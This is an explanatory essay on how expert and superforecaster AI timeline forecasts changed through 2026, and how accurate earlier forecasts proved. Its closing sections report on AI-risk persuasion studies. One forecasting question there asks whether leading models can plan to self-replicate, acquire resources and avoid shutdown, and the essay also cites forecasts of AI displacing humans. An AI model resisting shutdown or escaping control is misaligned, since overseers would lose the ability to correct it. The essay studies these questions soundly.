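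The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, collected in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and makes the same comparison for the public. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panellist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

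| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups moved up, and the superforecasters ended almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. The superforecasters may have been catching up with people who knew more, or the two groups may have reacted to the same news from different starting points. The gap between experts and the public grew over the same months, from 0.68 to 0.81.

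Although the average forecast rose over these months, individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than that.

The 2026 round also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower standard than superhuman AI. A footnote to the same post describes a system closer to that standard, which beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

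The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. A panel vote settles the question, so these are strictly forecasts of what panellists will say. For the same reason, the Forecasting Research Institute has had to reword an earlier result in *Introducing LEAP* that it had reported as a plain probability.

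The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

AGI as LEAP defines it should be easier to build than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human worker. LEAP's experts also answered about 16 months after the last AI Impacts respondents, so they had seen more progress. Yet their date for AGI is at least eight years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI. The panel vote may explain some of the difference, because panellists might take a while to recognise AGI. The two surveys also drew on different people. Someone who compared expert forecasts from different surveys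 over time could easily mistake such differences for a trend.

### Possibility and sufficiency

Pollsters have asked researchers less often whether superhuman AI is possible, or whether current methods can produce it, than when it will arrive. The available answers to the first two questions don't form a series over time like the one on timing.

Few experts seem to deny that human-level AI is possible. In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, 3.9% said that AGI was impossible. That is four people, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly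 be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%.

LEAP's results are consistent with this, though they don't measure the same thing. The median expert left a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. That 20% includes the chances that AGI arrives in a later century, that a disaster halts research, and that a panel refuses to call anything AGI. Doubt that AGI is possible can account for at most the rest.

Experts are far more divided about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. For its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they are enough. The share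 who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6% for superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

The two polls' questions are too different for the drop from 76% to 52.4% to show a swing towards current methods. A researcher who thinks that larger models will be enough only if combined with a steady supply of ordinary improvements would count among the 76% in the first poll but not the 52.4% in the second. The polls also reached different people, and chance alone could move the Cybernews figure by about 10 points either way.

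The Cybernews answers show that researchers' views on whether current methods are enough for AGI are only loosely connected to their views on when it will arrive. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five, which makes 66% in total. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have given both answers. Barring careless replies, these researchers think that current methods will fall short and that somebody will find what is missing within five years.

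### Has the disagreement shrunk?

The median forecast can move a long way without experts agreeing any more than before. The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys gives a crude check on whether agreement has grown. In 2016, the curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years and 50% after 45. In 2023, it reached 10% after about 4 years and 50% after about 24. The gap between the two points fell from 36 years to about 20, but the curve did not become tighter in proportion, since the 50% point was 5 times as far away as the 10% point in 2016 and about 6 times as far in 2023. AI Impacts also remarked that individuals "disagreed a lot" in 2023.

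An averaged curve also mixes two things, because it is wide if experts disagree and wide if each of them is unsure. For any set of forecasts weighted equally,

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on LEAP's early results, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts came to agree completely on their central estimates without becoming more certain, the variance would halve. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the forecast, would fall by only about 29%, so planners would still have to prepare for most of the original range of outcomes.

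Answers to LEAP's repeated question give a modest sign of real convergence. The share of matched experts who rated "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The chance that two of these experts picked at random would both have chosen that level therefore rose from about 14% to 28%. The superforecasters' most common choice also changed, from technology of the decade to technology of the century. But these answers concern how important AI will be by 2040, and an expert can expect AI to be the technology of the century without expecting it to outperform the best human experts at nearly everything.

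Opinions on AGI still range from the view that it already exists to the view that it never will, and the Cybernews poll found respondents who held each. Part of that disagreement is about what counts as AGI, since only 5.9% said that superintelligence already exists. But 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25, a gap that different definitions can't easily explain. The evidence that forecasts have moved earlier is therefore much better than the evidence that they have moved closer together.

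### A test for slow updating

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey since the first. One possible explanation is that researchers update too slowly, accounting for only part of the new evidence each time. If so, a forecaster could do better than the latest survey by assuming that the next one will give an even earlier date.

There is a standard way to test for this. A rational probability for a fixed event shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance of HLMI by 2045 and fully expects to say 40% next year. The researcher already has a reason to say 40% now. More generally,

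today's probability = the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by its chance.

The changes have to balance only on average. Someone waiting for a breakthrough may lower their probability slightly in most years and raise it sharply in the rare year when one happens. A run of small changes in one direction can therefore come from good reasoning, and it takes many revisions to tell good reasoning from bad.

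Median dates don't strictly follow the rule. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and a 60% chance that it will arrive in 2095, and expect to learn next year which is right. The median is now 2095. Next year there is a 40% chance that it will move to 2035, and otherwise it will stay where it is, so the forecaster already knows that any change will be to an earlier date. The probability of HLMI by 2045 does follow the rule. It is 40% today, and next year it has a 40% chance of being 100% and a 60% chance of being zero, which averages 40%.

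Each year that passes without HLMI pushes the median date later. For example, if HLMI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so the median date moves back a year for every year that passes. HLMI had not arrived by any of the four AI Impacts rounds, so with no other news and similar respondents, we would expect the forecast dates to have moved later. They moved earlier, which suggests that researchers saw evidence of progress strong enough to outweigh the effect of waiting.

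Even if we ignore this problem with medians, three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time. If slow updaters repeated the direction of their last revision 80% of the time, all three would match 64% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favour of slow updating.

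The actual evidence is weaker than that. The first revision moved the forecast by only a year or two, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved in the opposite direction over the same period. AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time, partly from new venues, so the surveys don't show how much individual researchers changed their minds. A single surprise, such as ChatGPT, could explain most of the total change.

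LEAP's question about impact is better suited to the test. Its target is fixed, the same people answer, and a rational person's expected level, like a probability, shouldn't drift. But the institute has repeated the question only once so far, and one upward revision can't show a pattern. If the panel's average keeps rising by similar amounts over the next few years, slow updating will become a much more plausible explanation.

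### Forecasters who revised in both directions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts later as well as earlier. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median estimate for this "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario. The group kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year.

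In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later again. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had. Much of the difference came from new assumptions about how far AI would speed up AI research before that point. Several newspapers then overstated the change by comparing the group's old most likely years with its new medians, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That comparison can show a shift even when a forecast hasn't changed, since Kokotajlo had held a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2028 at the same time.

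The group's revisions during 2026 all went the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's dates forward slightly and added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work and the other on revenue.

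The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that is superhuman at AI research but not necessarily at other intellectual work. Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish member of the group, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

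The group's forecasts moved in both directions, which is roughly what we would expect under the test from forecasters who take in news promptly. But the blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many of the November revisions, by this group and by others, made up for earlier failures to update, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving internally. TheZvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

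The group's record is too short to settle the question, and its members have changed both their models and their milestones. Overreaction would also produce reversals, because forecasters who read too much into each new estimate will have to keep correcting themselves. An outsider could predict those corrections just as well as a slow drift.

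## What happened to forecasts that could be checked

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive. But researchers and forecasters have made many smaller predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be checked to show how good they were. Some were very accurate, and others were wrong by decades.

### When experts become reliable

The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and found reliable judgement among astronomers, livestock judges and test pilots, but poor judgement among parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The reliable groups mostly worked on stable, repetitive problems and soon learned whether they had been right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in 2009, although Kahneman's career had focused on the errors of intuition and Klein's on its successes. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves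 trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has practised in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback.

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than treating every outcome as equally likely, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Experts forecasting in their own field were also no more accurate than experts from other fields.

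These conditions apply to forecasting, which is a different skill from knowing the subject. A mathematician gets constant feedback on whether proofs work, but hardly any on predictions of how long famous problems will stay open.

A one-year forecast about AI partly meets the conditions. Benchmark scores often follow a trend, and anyone who writes down a prediction can check it a year later, though few researchers do. A twenty-year forecast meets neither condition. Someone who began making both kinds of forecast in 2016 would by now have had about ten rounds of feedback on the one-year forecasts and none on the twenty-year ones. The methods behind today's trends may also be obsolete long before the twenty years are up.

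Even the best generalist forecasters earned their reputations on questions about the near future. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell apart events that would and wouldn't happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but a twenty-year forecast covers a period about 24 times as long as 300 days.

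### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, though he knew as much about AI as almost anyone alive. But one famous failure is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because people quote bold predictions that failed more often than cautious ones.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that finding relied on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the spreadsheet column they had used to identify experts recorded something else, and they agreed. The predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish a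 date, who may have been unusually excited about AI, and many of the dates were still in the future.

### The same milestones, six years apart

The AI Impacts surveys provide a better test because Grace chose respondents systematically and asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022. But only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. The surveys asked about human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates from both surveys with what had happened by 2023.

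The 2016 panel did very well. Six milestones came earlier than its median dates and six came later. The only result outside the panel's 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 panel did badly. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than it predicted and none later, and the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

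The absence of late milestones means nothing, since the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024. The eight very early ones are harder to dismiss, because a well-calibrated panel would expect only about three of 32 milestones ever to arrive that early. Some had already been achieved before the survey, which may have confused respondents. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. But ChatGPT met five others within three months of the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

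Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem and would have chosen the same wait in any year. If so, the predicted dates should have been six years later in the second survey than in the first. The dates should not have changed if researchers had a fixed date in mind. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because its usual wait for medium-hard tasks happened to be about right that year.

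One product reached all five of the ChatGPT milestones, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. This makes the 2022 panel's record look a little less bad than it does from the raw count alone.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 gives the most direct comparison of experts with superforecasters. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

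| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

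The experts were less wrong on all four forecasts. If the outcomes had been independent, multiplying the entries in each column would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But faster progress in language models was behind all four outcomes. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The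 experts' better AI forecasts could reflect knowledge of AI, but enthusiasm for their own field would produce much the same pattern.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

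The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Someone who needs a forecast a few years ahead should probably start with the trend and ask the experts what might change it.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked 277 of its experts about the rest. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037.

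A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's Olympiad results and to how easily mathematics can be checked. Most of them thought incremental improvements to current language models would be enough. Many with low forecasts argued that such models could not produce the new concepts these problems required. One wrote that even the novel results AI had obtained would be very easy for top mathematicians.

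OpenAI announced the first solution on 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after LEAP closed its survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the standard equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The successful group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

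On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and written it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities described the checks the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had accepted the proof.

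*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says he chose the combination of ideas to pursue and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. That would count as substantial assistance on any ordinary reading, and the Navier–Stokes proof needed even less human mathematics.

The LEAP forecast's error is harder to judge. Several experts with low forecasts noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. They may therefore have been forecasting when the institute would award a prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, and the institute has not decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean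 for mathematics?*. Still, the mathematics was done more than a decade before the date at which the median expert's forecast passed 50%.

Other forecasters were no closer. The 2016 AI Impacts panel gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2066, and the 2022 panel moved this to 2037. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

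One 10% event proves little, because well-calibrated forecasters see them happen too. If the experts underestimated AI so much that their "10%" events really happened 30% of the time, the Navier–Stokes proof would be three times as likely as if they were well calibrated. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely would move to 75% in favour of underestimation, which is a noticeable change but not conclusive. Picking out a forecast after it has failed can also mislead, because LEAP's experts have answered dozens of questions, and anyone who looks through enough 10% forecasts will find a few that came true.

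A second such event would triple the odds again if it were independent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a candidate. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, already far above the historical rate of one in 25 years. But the Riemann proof was not independent of what came before. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, and Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with an OpenAI announcement from the same day. Mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. One jump in AI's mathematical ability explains nearly all of this, so the combined ratio should be much nearer to 3 than to 9.

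The reasons that the LEAP experts gave may be more informative than their probabilities. Some said that language models could not do deep mathematics, which now looks wrong, at least if the unreleased models behind these proofs resemble their predecessors. But in mathematics a computer can check whether an answer is right, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An expert who accepted that view could admit the error about mathematics and barely change a forecast for superhuman AI.

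### How long a task can AI finish?

LEAP has also collected forecasts about METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

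The forecast was nearly met within three weeks, with more than seven months to go. It could still prove fairly accurate if progress slows, and a single new model can change this record a lot. The longer-range forecast looks more doubtful. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028, but eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings from the May figure.

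How long those doublings should take depends on very noisy measurements. At 50% success, METR's more familiar standard, the horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. If the true figure was 5 hours, the horizon was doubling about every eight months. Even at that pace, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours in the spring of 2027.

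The measurements got noisier as models improved. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the Mythos preview could complete some roughly 16-hour tasks, near the limit of what METR could test, and that METR warned about measurements at that level.

A forecast can also predict benchmark results correctly but misjudge how useful AI will be at real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic, and METR has acknowledged several of the differences from real work. A computer scores every task, none involves interacting with other people, and few penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same case with data from inside AI companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations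 of METR's chart implied. Experts who expected AI's usefulness to grow slowly may therefore prove to have been better forecasters than the benchmark record suggests.

### Forecasters who were about right

Not everyone has underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its followers to predict the year-end results, and 421 people did. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

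| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
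| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. That is a much better record than the XPT's, but the forecasters had to predict only one year ahead instead of three. About two thirds of them also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

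The respondents were also an unusual group. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Their success shows that it is feasible to forecast benchmark results a year ahead, but not that the wider field was doing it well.

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies were already taking in about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, someone who assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they expected the public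 to worry about technology much more than it did.

The surprises cluster in mathematics and benchmarks, but some occurred elsewhere. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's highest figure roughly equals METR's lowest.

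### Do accurate forecasters have better long-range views?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. So the XPT doesn't show that people with good short-run records share a view of the long run that a forecaster could adopt.

That result concerns how dangerous the century will be. Someone may expect superhuman AI by 2030 and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2070 and think it will be a disaster, so the XPT correlations are not direct evidence about arrival dates. The correlations are also rough, because a score based on 38 questions, several of which moved together, depends a good deal on luck. That luck pulls a correlation towards zero even when a real relationship exists.

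The AI Digest survey bears more directly on timing. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the group was about right on benchmarks, which would naively suggest that HLMI is on track for the group's median date of 2030. But if people with later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well, the results can't favour the earlier date. People with earlier and later dates may differ mainly over what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI.

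Three of the project's own staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, a good record for people known for predicting early dates. But the two lower-ranked, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Their long-range forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI can speed up AI research.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of less than 1.1, which is almost no evidence about which group was right.

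## What changes experts' minds

Experts who disagree can move closer if one side persuades the other or if events change what both believe. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested persuasion twice, and neither side moved much. Some prominent people have changed their minds because of results, but others saw the same results and kept their longer timelines.

### Two attempts at persuasion

The first attempt to change experts' minds was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Afterwards, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues conclude in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

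Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. In July 2023 Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

The institute had already run a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics from the XPT who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well and were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended most of them.

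All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks they argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

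| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the concerned group's five-point drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

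Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate either. When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the lists matched well. Both groups knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make powerful AI safe.

The study probably understates how much argument can change the minds of experts in general. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and it recruited no one who was undecided. The sceptics had already taken part in one persuasion tournament without changing their minds.

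### The search for a deciding question

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each. Four questions got a fuller treatment of about an hour.

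For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their risk estimate would be after one. The researchers could then work out the estimate after a "no", because

risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with the median pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

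| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between the pair from about 23 percentage points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. After weighting each answer by how likely the pair think it is, the researchers expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one point. Any convergence would come mostly from Yael becoming less worried after a "no".

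Some of experts' apparent resistance to changing their minds comes from arithmetic rather than stubbornness. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or more, because their current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A confident sceptic will therefore always look hard to move in advance, even one who would respond sensibly to surprising evidence.

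One of the 33 questions asked whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The sceptics' median risk estimate would have been 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". The concerned group's would have been 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no". So in 2023, neither group expected the answer to do much to resolve their disagreement about danger.

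For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Following well-informed colleagues is sensible, since they may have noticed something important. But if experts mostly wait for their own side to move, opinion will shift in blocs, and a hundred experts changing their minds may provide little more evidence than one.

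### Agreeing on feasibility, disagreeing on danger

Both of these studies were about risk, and people who agree that superhuman AI is coming can still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. Among the 22 participants, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet the two groups' final estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

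They also disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Experts can agree that powerful AI will exist this century and still disagree about its effects, so their failure to agree on risk is poor evidence that they can't agree on feasibility.

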